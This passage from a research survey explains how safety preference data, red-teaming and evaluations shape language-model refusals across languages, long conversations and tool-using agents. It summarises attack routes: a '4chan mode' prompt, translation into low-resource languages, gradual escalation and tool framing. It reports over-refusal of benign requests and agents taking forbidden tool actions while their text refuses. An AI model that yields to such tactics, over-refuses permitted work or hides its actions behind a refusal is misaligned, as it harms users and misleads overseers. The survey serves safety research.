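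Anthropic had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were much less common. The instructions encouraged the workers who wrote the attacks to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing material, which may partly explain why some of the most serious topics were rare.

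Attack success also varied by topic. Attempts to elicit unethical but non-violent behaviour succeeded more often than the other common types, perhaps because they were subtler. In a memo on the study, Anthropic says that workers judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those about digital piracy.

Some kinds of attack were absent from the data. No worker asked for a harmful program, although the models had learned from Python code. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if told to enter "4chan mode", after the message board, but the released data contain no attacks of this kind. Workers did ask for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the workers had the expertise to judge the answers. A worker without that knowledge might prefer a dangerous but plain recipe to a useless one full of alarming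 language.

### Harmful responses marked as preferred

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset combines comparisons from attacks with comparisons from ordinary requests for help, which make up about 73% of it. By 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work behind it, and developers had used the dataset to train over 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined its contents in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

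They first read 400 conversations from the harmless portion to work out a set of categories. Then they drew a random tenth of its roughly 42,000 preferred responses and labelled these 4,200 by hand:

| Preferred response | Share | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The assistant declines for safety reasons or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The assistant produces nonsense, repeats the question or doesn't understand it |
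| Harmful | 43.7% | The assistant answers the harmful request or expresses harmful views about a minority |

In the harmful cases, the annotator chose between a bad response and a worse one, which Chehbouni and colleagues call an "illusion of choice".

With 4,200 responses, sampling error is only about ±1.5 percentage points, so the labelling is a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers labelled the responses themselves, with one person per conversation. They also accepted the crowdworkers' idea of what was harmful, and the workers' prompts ranged from violent crime to "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" An ordinary answer to that question could have been labelled harmful, since the acceptable category was meant for refusals and warnings. The true share of harmful responses may therefore be somewhat lower than 43.7%. It would still be large, and it is consistent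 with Meta's report that both responses were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons for Llama 2.

### What a choice between two bad responses teaches

Comparing two harmful responses gives a reward model some information, since vague instructions for a crime are less dangerous than precise ones. But like any comparison within one group of responses, it does not show whether a refusal should score higher than either.

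Suppose a starting model responds to some request with detailed instructions 50% of the time, vague instructions 45% of the time and a refusal 5% of the time. Annotators compare only the two kinds of instructions, and the reward model learns to score the vague ones $4\beta$ higher. Its score for a refusal comes only from what it learned on other prompts, and the formula for the optimum gives very different models depending on that score.

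| Score of a refusal | Detailed instructions | Vague instructions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\beta$ below vague instructions | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Same as vague instructions | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| $4\beta$ above vague instructions | 0.3% | 14% | 86% |

All three reward models fit the comparisons equally well. In the top row, training makes the worst response rare but raises the total share of harmful responses from 95% to almost 99%.

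Before they use the comparisons, many developers also fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred responses, ignoring the rejected ones. If 43.7% of the preferred responses in the harmless portion of the Helpful and Harmless data are harmful, a developer who does this with that data is directly training the model to give harmful answers.

The unhelpful responses cause another problem. When an annotator sensibly prefers a confused reply to a racist one, the model may learn that confusion is a good way to handle a sensitive subject.

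### What models learned from the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this on three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They fine-tuned each model on preferred responses and then applied DPO, using three variants of the data: the helpful portion alone, the full dataset, and a filtered variant that left out every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "American" or "young".

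The researchers then sampled 25 responses to each prompt in XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
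| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Despite its flaws, the harmless portion taught the models to refuse. It also caused over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the apparent refusals were probably confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from GPT-2 trained on the full data, up from 0.1% with the helpful portion alone, and the models often apologised for not understanding the question. A search for apologies can easily count such replies as safe behaviour.

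The identity terms "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion of the data, where people were trying to provoke the assistant, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful portion. To measure the effect on refusals, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts related to discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

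Filtering reduced the refusal rate on safe prompts for almost all the identity terms. This supports the idea that the models had learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of danger, much like the hate-speech classifiers that ToxiGen was meant to correct. But filtering also removed safety examples, and all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts afterwards. Removing the same number of examples at random would have shown how much of the change came from the identity terms.

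### Open data from 2022 and private data since then

Researchers still study the Helpful and Harmless data. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a November 2026 study of why models flatter and agree with their users, analyses it alongside two other datasets. But laboratories keep their current preference data private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit on the data behind today's leading chatbots.

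The share of harmful preferred responses has probably fallen a great deal as the models that write the responses have improved. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt 70% of the time, two independent responses will both be harmful 49% of the time. If it does so 5% of the time, both will be harmful in only 0.25% of pairs. About 90% of pairs will then contain two safe responses, and fewer than 10% will contain one of each. Better models therefore create a different problem, because annotators see few harmful responses unless someone looks for prompts that produce them.

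Real pairs are even less informative than this calculation suggests, because a prompt that draws one harmful response tends to draw another. Meta's figures for Llama 2 imply that 44% of the responses in its safety comparisons were unsafe. If the two responses in a pair had been independent, about half the pairs would have contained one safe and one unsafe response, but only 18% did.

The narrow range of people and topics is less likely to have disappeared by itself, since better models don't make annotators think of new attacks. Laboratories may well have hired more varied testers and outside experts since 2022, but outsiders can't confirm this because the data is private.

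### Votes against refusals

Other open data come from users who had no instructions about safety. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can send a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better response. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024. Developers use these votes to rank models and sometimes to train them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find what people reward in such data without deciding beforehand what to look for. The method converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any given pair. A language model then uses examples to describe each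 feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for its length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning response was often unsafe. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered a response's chance of winning, by 14 points. In the Helpful and Harmless data the preference was reversed, and going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

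A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory judgements about refusals. The regression shows only correlations, so it can't prove that refusing caused the losses, but a reward model can learn from a correlation as easily as from a causal relationship.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original LMArena data, and it picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe responses. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the test.

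A modest number of bad labels can evidently make a reward model much less accurate. But even the corrected model got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment didn't measure how often a chatbot trained with it would respond harmfully.

### Labels that depend on who or what assigns them

Even people trying to judge harm often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attackers' own. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55.

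*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators: labelling mistakes, unclear instructions, and real differences in values. Each needs a different remedy. Checking labels more carefully can catch mistakes, for example, but it won't settle whether a crude joke is harmful. An ordinary preference dataset records only the final choice, so someone who finds a strange label usually can't tell which cause produced it.

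In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (October 2026) tried to make the steps behind a label visible. Their labels come from an AI system rather than from people. The language model Llama 3.3 70B answers fixed questions about the prompt and each response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules convert the answers into a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is preferred. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored answers and see which answer or rule was responsible.

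For comparison, the researchers had the same Llama model judge pairs directly, with the rules described in its instructions. Both methods picked a winner on 443 pairs, but they disagreed on 93 of them, or 21%, despite using the same model and much the same policy. The pairs came from those that the rule-based method had selected, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in preference data generally. The study also doesn't establish which label was right in each case.

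A check against six human raters on 200 prompts found two weaknesses in the recorded answers. Llama classified 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when the human verdict was that they weren't, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, such an error can make an unnecessary refusal look justified. Llama also failed to give a usable answer for eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, because it responded with refusals or messages of support instead of classifying them. It gave usable answers for all the other prompts, so an automated pipeline that silently discarded these eight would report a 96% success rate while losing more than a third of its harmful self-harm examples. However, no prompts failed this way in the data used for training.

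Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on the 443 pairs with each set of labels, repeating every run five times. The model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when trained with the rule-based labels, and 45.6% when trained with the direct judge's labels. It refused toxic prompts at nearly the same rate with both sets, 85.0% and 84.8% respectively. The disputed labels clearly affected over-refusal but had little effect on refusals of toxic prompts. Refusals are only a rough measure of safety here, because the software looked for set phrases in the first 400 characters and would count a harmful answer that began with a refusal as safe.

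### Languages with little or no safety data

English dominates all of this material. On Chatbot Arena, 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) is a systematic review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that 113 of the 144 datasets in the review, or 78.5%, were exclusively in English. The count includes test sets as well as training data, and it weights all datasets equally regardless of size. It also doesn't show which datasets developers use, and the review found that they use only a small fraction.

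Krasnodębska and colleagues generated over 4,000 new comparisons in each of 12 European languages. An ordinary Llama model wrote the preferred response, which was always a refusal, and a version with its refusals disabled wrote the rejected one. In a manual check of 1,200 pairs, every preferred response was a valid refusal. These pairs avoid the choice between two bad responses that is common in the Helpful and Harmless data. But since all the prompts are harmful, the pairs can't teach a model when not to refuse.

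A dataset that lists many languages may offer very little in some of them. In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, which gave 25 parts: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each part they filled in 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether a native speaker had reviewed it and whether anyone could download it. They checked the answers against each dataset's paper, documentation and, where possible, released files.

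Native speakers wrote most of the text in five of the seven Hausa parts and five of the ten Swahili parts, compared with three of the eight French parts. However, nearly all of the native Hausa and Swahili text comes from Twitter, much of it is labeled only for hate speech or sentiment, and none of it covers self-harm or sexual content. The counts also overstate the variety of the data. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 posts combines three collections that the researchers had already examined, and the released version of one Hausa dataset contains only 300 of the 986 prompts that its paper describes.

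Translation fills the gaps better for some languages than for others. One project used the same steps to translate safety policies and example conversations into Hausa and Swahili. On the project's own quality scale, the Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, which was below its threshold for acceptable quality. The translated conversations scored higher, at 96.99 and 93.31.

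One person graded each part in this audit. Many of the datasets contain labelled posts or test prompts, not comparisons between responses. Those datasets matter for preference fine-tuning mainly because developers can use them to write prompts and to train or check judges. The largest collection that Onuoha and colleagues examined contains 1.91 million examples for training models that detect harmful text. The examples cover 17 languages, including French but not Hausa or Swahili.

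## Controlled tests on inputs that the training data rarely cover

Controlled tests can show whether models respond harmfully more often in languages and situations where audits find that safety data are scarce, which the audits alone cannot show. In these tests, researchers keep the intent of a harmful request the same, change one feature of the input, such as its language, and compare how often the same model responds harmfully.

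Changing the chosen feature tends to change other things too. A translation may be clumsy, and the judge may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. A model that writes a language badly may also give a useless answer where it would have given a dangerous one in English. Even a difference that none of these problems explains doesn't prove that missing training data caused it, although retraining a model on the missing kind of data can help to show whether it did.

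### One request in 60 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a dataset called MSafeTemp to make such comparisons across 60 languages. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers had the model Gemma 4 31B replace the few words that make a request harmful with a labelled gap, such as "illicit substance". The rest of the sentence is harmless enough for the model to translate, and it can then fill the gap in the new language.

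Filling the same template with different terms produces matched prompts. Generic harmful terms produce a translated version of the request, and the names of local groups, events or institutions produce a localised one. Harmless terms produce a benign version, so a question about making an illegal drug at home might become one about making soap. Refusing the benign version counts as over-refusal.

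The researchers expanded 200 direct requests from HarmBench into about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages. They also expanded 2,500 requests from WildGuardMix, nearly all of which already had a manipulative framing, into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They reserved all prompts derived from 500 of the WildGuardMix requests for testing. Native or fluent speakers with safety experience made 600 checks in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, so some of the apparent over-refusals may be reasonable.

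The table shows how often eight open models responded harmfully to the HarmBench prompts, and how often they refused the benign twins.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Benign twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
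| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Testing Olmo-3.1-32B only in English would have been badly misleading. The model gave no harmful responses to the 200 English originals, and its harmful response rate on the English templates, which supply many more prompts, was only 0.2%. After translation, its average rate was 13.7%, ranging from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian.

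On average, Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English than in translation, although its rates in Yoruba, Nepali, Japanese and Bengali were higher than in English. Its low rates in some other languages may come partly from refusing prompts almost indiscriminately. On the WildGuardMix prompts, it refused 50.2% of the benign twins in Dutch and 46.8% in Hungarian, but only 1.3% in English.

Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful responses to at most 0.5% of prompts in both collections, whether the prompts were in English, translated or localised. Its highest rate for any single language on the translated HarmBench prompts was 1.2%, in Zulu. It refused few of the HarmBench twins but 17.0% of the WildGuardMix ones. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful responses about as rarely, but it refused 45.1% of the WildGuardMix twins.

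The rate of harmful responses also varied widely by topic. Olmo responded harmfully to 29.7% of the translated WildGuardMix prompts about digital crime but only 2.3% of those about erotic content.

All the models ran at temperature 0, so these figures are shares of prompts, not failure probabilities. A prompt can draw a harmful response in one language or wording even if it doesn't in most others. Each of the 500 WildGuardMix test prompts had roughly 600 variants across languages and fillings. Among the English originals that Olmo refused, 93% had at least one variant that drew a harmful response, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-27B.

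The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-score a sample of responses from smaller Llama and Apertus models, and both alternative judges were more lenient than the main judge. In three comparisons, the main judge's scores gave a higher harmful-response rate in translation than in English. The rate was also higher in translation in all three under one alternative judge, and in two under the other.

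### Localised requests and implicit harm

Localised requests were less successful than translated ones against most models, but more successful against Apertus-8B. To separate the effect of local names from that of rewording, the researchers ran a smaller test in 12 languages with the wording fixed. The success rates with generic and local terms were 11.2% and 13.1% respectively for Apertus-8B, and 14.0% and 13.3% for Olmo.

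The overall rates were similar, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in either version worked in both. A test set made only of translations would therefore miss many failures, even if its average rate was about right.

The requests in MSafeTemp still have fairly explicit harmful intent. Implicit harm is harder to test with templates because it often depends on what the reader knows about a place or a group. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one in which GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe advice in Hausa, such as recommending toxic products. The same model responded harmfully to only 0.5% of the HarmBench requests translated into Hausa. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect someone who asks whether a local product is safe, because the question is not a harmful request and the model needs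 to know what the product is to answer it safely.

The review also cites evaluations that found subtle stereotypes that ordinary safety benchmarks often miss, and work showing that some harms change meaning in translation. A translated test can therefore measure a different harm from the one its designers intended.

### Retraining on the missing languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also used MSafeTemp to train models. They fine-tuned each one on refusals of harmful prompts, helpful answers to benign ones and general instruction data, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own responses. The table gives averages over all 60 languages on HarmBench prompts, none of which they had used for training.

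| Model | Harmful: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses, but it also increased over-refusal in three of the four models. DPO then reduced over-refusal in those three. DPO did more for over-refusal than for safety because few of its training pairs concerned harmful prompts (5,088 of 58,272 for Apertus-8B). The fine-tuned Apertus-8B almost never complied with such prompts, so the researchers had few harmful responses to use.

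The training data covered 44 languages, and the models improved almost as much in 16 languages that the data didn't cover. This supports the idea that poor coverage caused part of the gap, but it suggests that developers don't need separate data for every language.

The training and test prompts came from the same template method, so the gains may be smaller for requests that people write themselves. On the multilingual Aya red-teaming set, all four models started at 2.1% or below and ended at 0.5% or below. On a test of toxic text completions, two models improved and two got slightly worse. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

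Olmo-3-7B's improvement came with more refusals of the benign twins, almost entirely in languages other than English. Its average refusal rate on these twins rose from 2.7% to 19.8% over all languages but stayed at about 10% in English.

### When English safety training carries over

An earlier experiment had suggested that English data might be enough. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO to six models using 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models toxic sentence openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. An opening counted as a failure if at least one of the 25 was toxic.

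| Model | Before English DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters to save computing power. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that transfer was stronger for languages in which the model matched sentences well with their English translations. They trace this to parts of the model that respond to toxic text in several languages.

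Refusing harmful requests has transferred less reliably across languages than continuing toxic sentences politely. In a 2023 experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages (those with little training text) succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found uneven transfer when they trained refusals only in English and tested other European languages. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid toxic text by making insults and threats less likely in general, but to refuse a request it has to recognise what the person wants.

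In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues looked for this recognition inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how its internal activity differed between harmful and safe English prompts, then calculated how much of that difference reappeared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% reappeared in nearly every case, and sometimes the difference pointed slightly the opposite way. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%.

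The study didn't measure responses, and a weak English-like signal doesn't show that a model will comply, because the model could recognise harm in Hausa through different internal activity. The larger Llama in the MSafeTemp tests fits the pattern only partly. Its rates of harmful responses to translated requests were nearly the same in Swahili (10.5%) and Hausa (11.0%), but its rates for localised requests were 2.3% in Swahili and 19.9% in Hausa.

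In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured what speakers of other languages lose when safety training does carry over. They gave harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to four large models and to copies of those models whose refusals they had disabled. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which response was more helpful, and they used the copies' share of wins to measure the loss from safety training.

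Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and in many cases it also reduced harmful responses less. Chinese speakers often got almost the same reduction in harmful responses as English speakers but lost more helpfulness. Refusals explained only part of the loss. Even when the versions with and without safety training both answered, the safety-trained one tended to give fewer practical details and cover less of the subject. Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages because its safety training had little effect in them.

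Transfer therefore seems to work best when the behaviour is simple and the model represents the language much as it represents English. English results alone can't show whether these conditions hold for a particular language. A low rate of harmful responses can also hide a large loss of helpfulness.

### Long conversations

Anthropic's red-teaming conversations typically lasted about four turns, and much other safety data consists of single prompts. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps asking. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the persistent user, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 judged every response.

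For the first 11 messages, the researchers generated two alternatives at each step and scored every branch of the resulting tree. Scoring every branch becomes impossible in longer conversations, so they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request and followed them to message 101, by which point the assistant had responded 51 times.

| Model | Request | Safe first responses | Safe 6th responses | Safe 51st responses |
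|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline was steepest near the start. It continued while the same classifier rated the simulated user's messages as less and less openly harmful. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the conversation and make further compliance more likely. But a user can still ask for the next piece of something dangerous in a follow-up question that looks harmless.

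The experiment can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of the user's persistence, since both increase together. Putting the same request after 50 harmless exchanges would help separate them. Two requests are also far too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the judge may have flagged some medical answers that weren't dangerous. Still, there was a large drop for all six combinations of model and request.

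*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that several leading models that looked robust on single prompts could fail quickly in a structured conversation. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They responded harmfully to 52.5% of attacks that opened innocently and escalated gradually. Safety retraining reduced that rate to 15%, compared with 32.5% and 22.5% for two existing training methods.

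### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by sending an email, transferring money or changing a record. A safe agent must avoid harmful actions as well as harmful text, but the usual training examples contain only text.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and moved in steps from ordinary conversation to tool use. They first added instructions written for an agent without providing any tools, then listed the tools but told the model to answer in words, and finally told it to carry out the task with the tools. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

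| Model | Conversation | Agent instructions only | Tools listed | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
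| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Agent instructions alone had little consistent effect, but refusals fell in every model once the tools were visible. The sizes of these drops, from the second column to the third, are uncertain because the measurement method also changed. A language model judged the responses in the two conditions without tools, while software checked for the relevant tool calls in the others. The further drop in the last column doesn't have this problem, and it is large for several models.

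Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether individual refusals carried over from chat to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions that mentioned specific tools. They used twenty fixed rules to identify forbidden actions, such as bypassing a required approval. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to a forbidden action with tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

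Command R's figure is low only because it used a tool for just 11% of the harmful requests. Every time it did, the action was forbidden. Safety reminders in the instructions cut the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

A model can refuse in its text while carrying out the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts such cases in six models. When the instructions encouraged tool use, a forbidden tool call accompanied 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals and 7.2% of Claude's. Anyone who read only the text would have counted these responses as safe. The figures date from February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

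Tools can weaken refusals even when the model uses them only to examine something. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports this on three safety benchmarks for models that use tools to analyse images. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response restored some of the refusals, which suggests that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate after it.

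### Gaps that have narrowed and gaps that persist

The language gap has nearly closed for some recent open models, at least for single direct requests. Between the first version of Apertus-8B and version 1.5, for example, the rate of harmful responses to translated HarmBench requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, but the rate of refusals of matched benign requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

Despite its low average, version 1.5 also still does badly in several African languages. Its harmful response rate was 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu, and it reached 38.6% for localised requests in Hausa. Version 1.5 responded harmfully to 24.6% of localised requests placed in standard manipulative framings, not much below the first version's 31.8%. Qwen3.5-27B responded harmfully to less than 0.1% of the same prompts, but it refused 31.1% of the harmless prompts with such framings.

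The gap in refusal rates between conversation and tool use may also be narrowing. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, the four newest models (Ministral-3, GPT-OSS and the two Gemma-4 models) had refusal rates 16 to 27 percentage points lower in tool use than in conversation, compared with 28 to 84 points lower for the four older Llama and Qwen models. The models differ in much more than age, though. Even a 16-point drop means that a model carries out many harmful tasks it would refuse to discuss.

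Long conversations show the least sign of improvement. GPT-OSS-20B responded harmfully to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench requests, but more than 60% of its responses were unsafe by the end of the long conversations. Gemma-4-26B, a 2026 model, did worse than the older and much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on both requests.

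## Studies of what changes inside the model

Controlled tests can show which inputs lead to harmful responses, but not what training changed in the model to make those responses rare on other inputs. To study those changes, researchers with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can compare them before and after preference fine-tuning and trace how the model produces each token. Nearly all of these studies use small open models.

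### Layers, neurons and the running state

A language model represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates many times before it predicts the next token. In GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then 4,096 neurons each add a vector to the residual stream.

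Every neuron has two vectors of its own, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. If $x$ is the running state, the neurons of one layer together add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $f$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero. A neuron is therefore active when the running state points in roughly the same direction as the neuron's key, and it then adds a multiple of its value vector to the running state. After the last layer, the model compares the running state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the token probabilities. If a neuron's value vector points towards the vectors for swearwords, the neuron makes swearwords more likely whenever it is active.

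### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's running state, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It correctly classified about 94% of the comments held back for testing. The probe is a single direction in the space of running states, so they could search for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Many of the closest ones promoted swearwords, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final running state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

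The researchers then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The average score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the original and tuned weights stayed above 0.99 for every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors.

That figure is weak evidence by itself, since a short fine-tuning run usually changes weights very little, whatever the model learns. The drop in the toxic neurons' activity was more informative. Tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift of the running state away from the toxic neurons' keys.

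When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, average toxicity went back up to 0.458. DPO had left the mechanism for producing toxic text in place and bypassed it. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty causes these small, scattered changes, but they didn't test this by varying the penalty.

### The rest of DPO's effect

Lee later co-wrote a correction to this account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). The team studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the activity of the toxic neurons to its average level after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO did, so lower activity in these neurons accounts for only part of DPO's effect.

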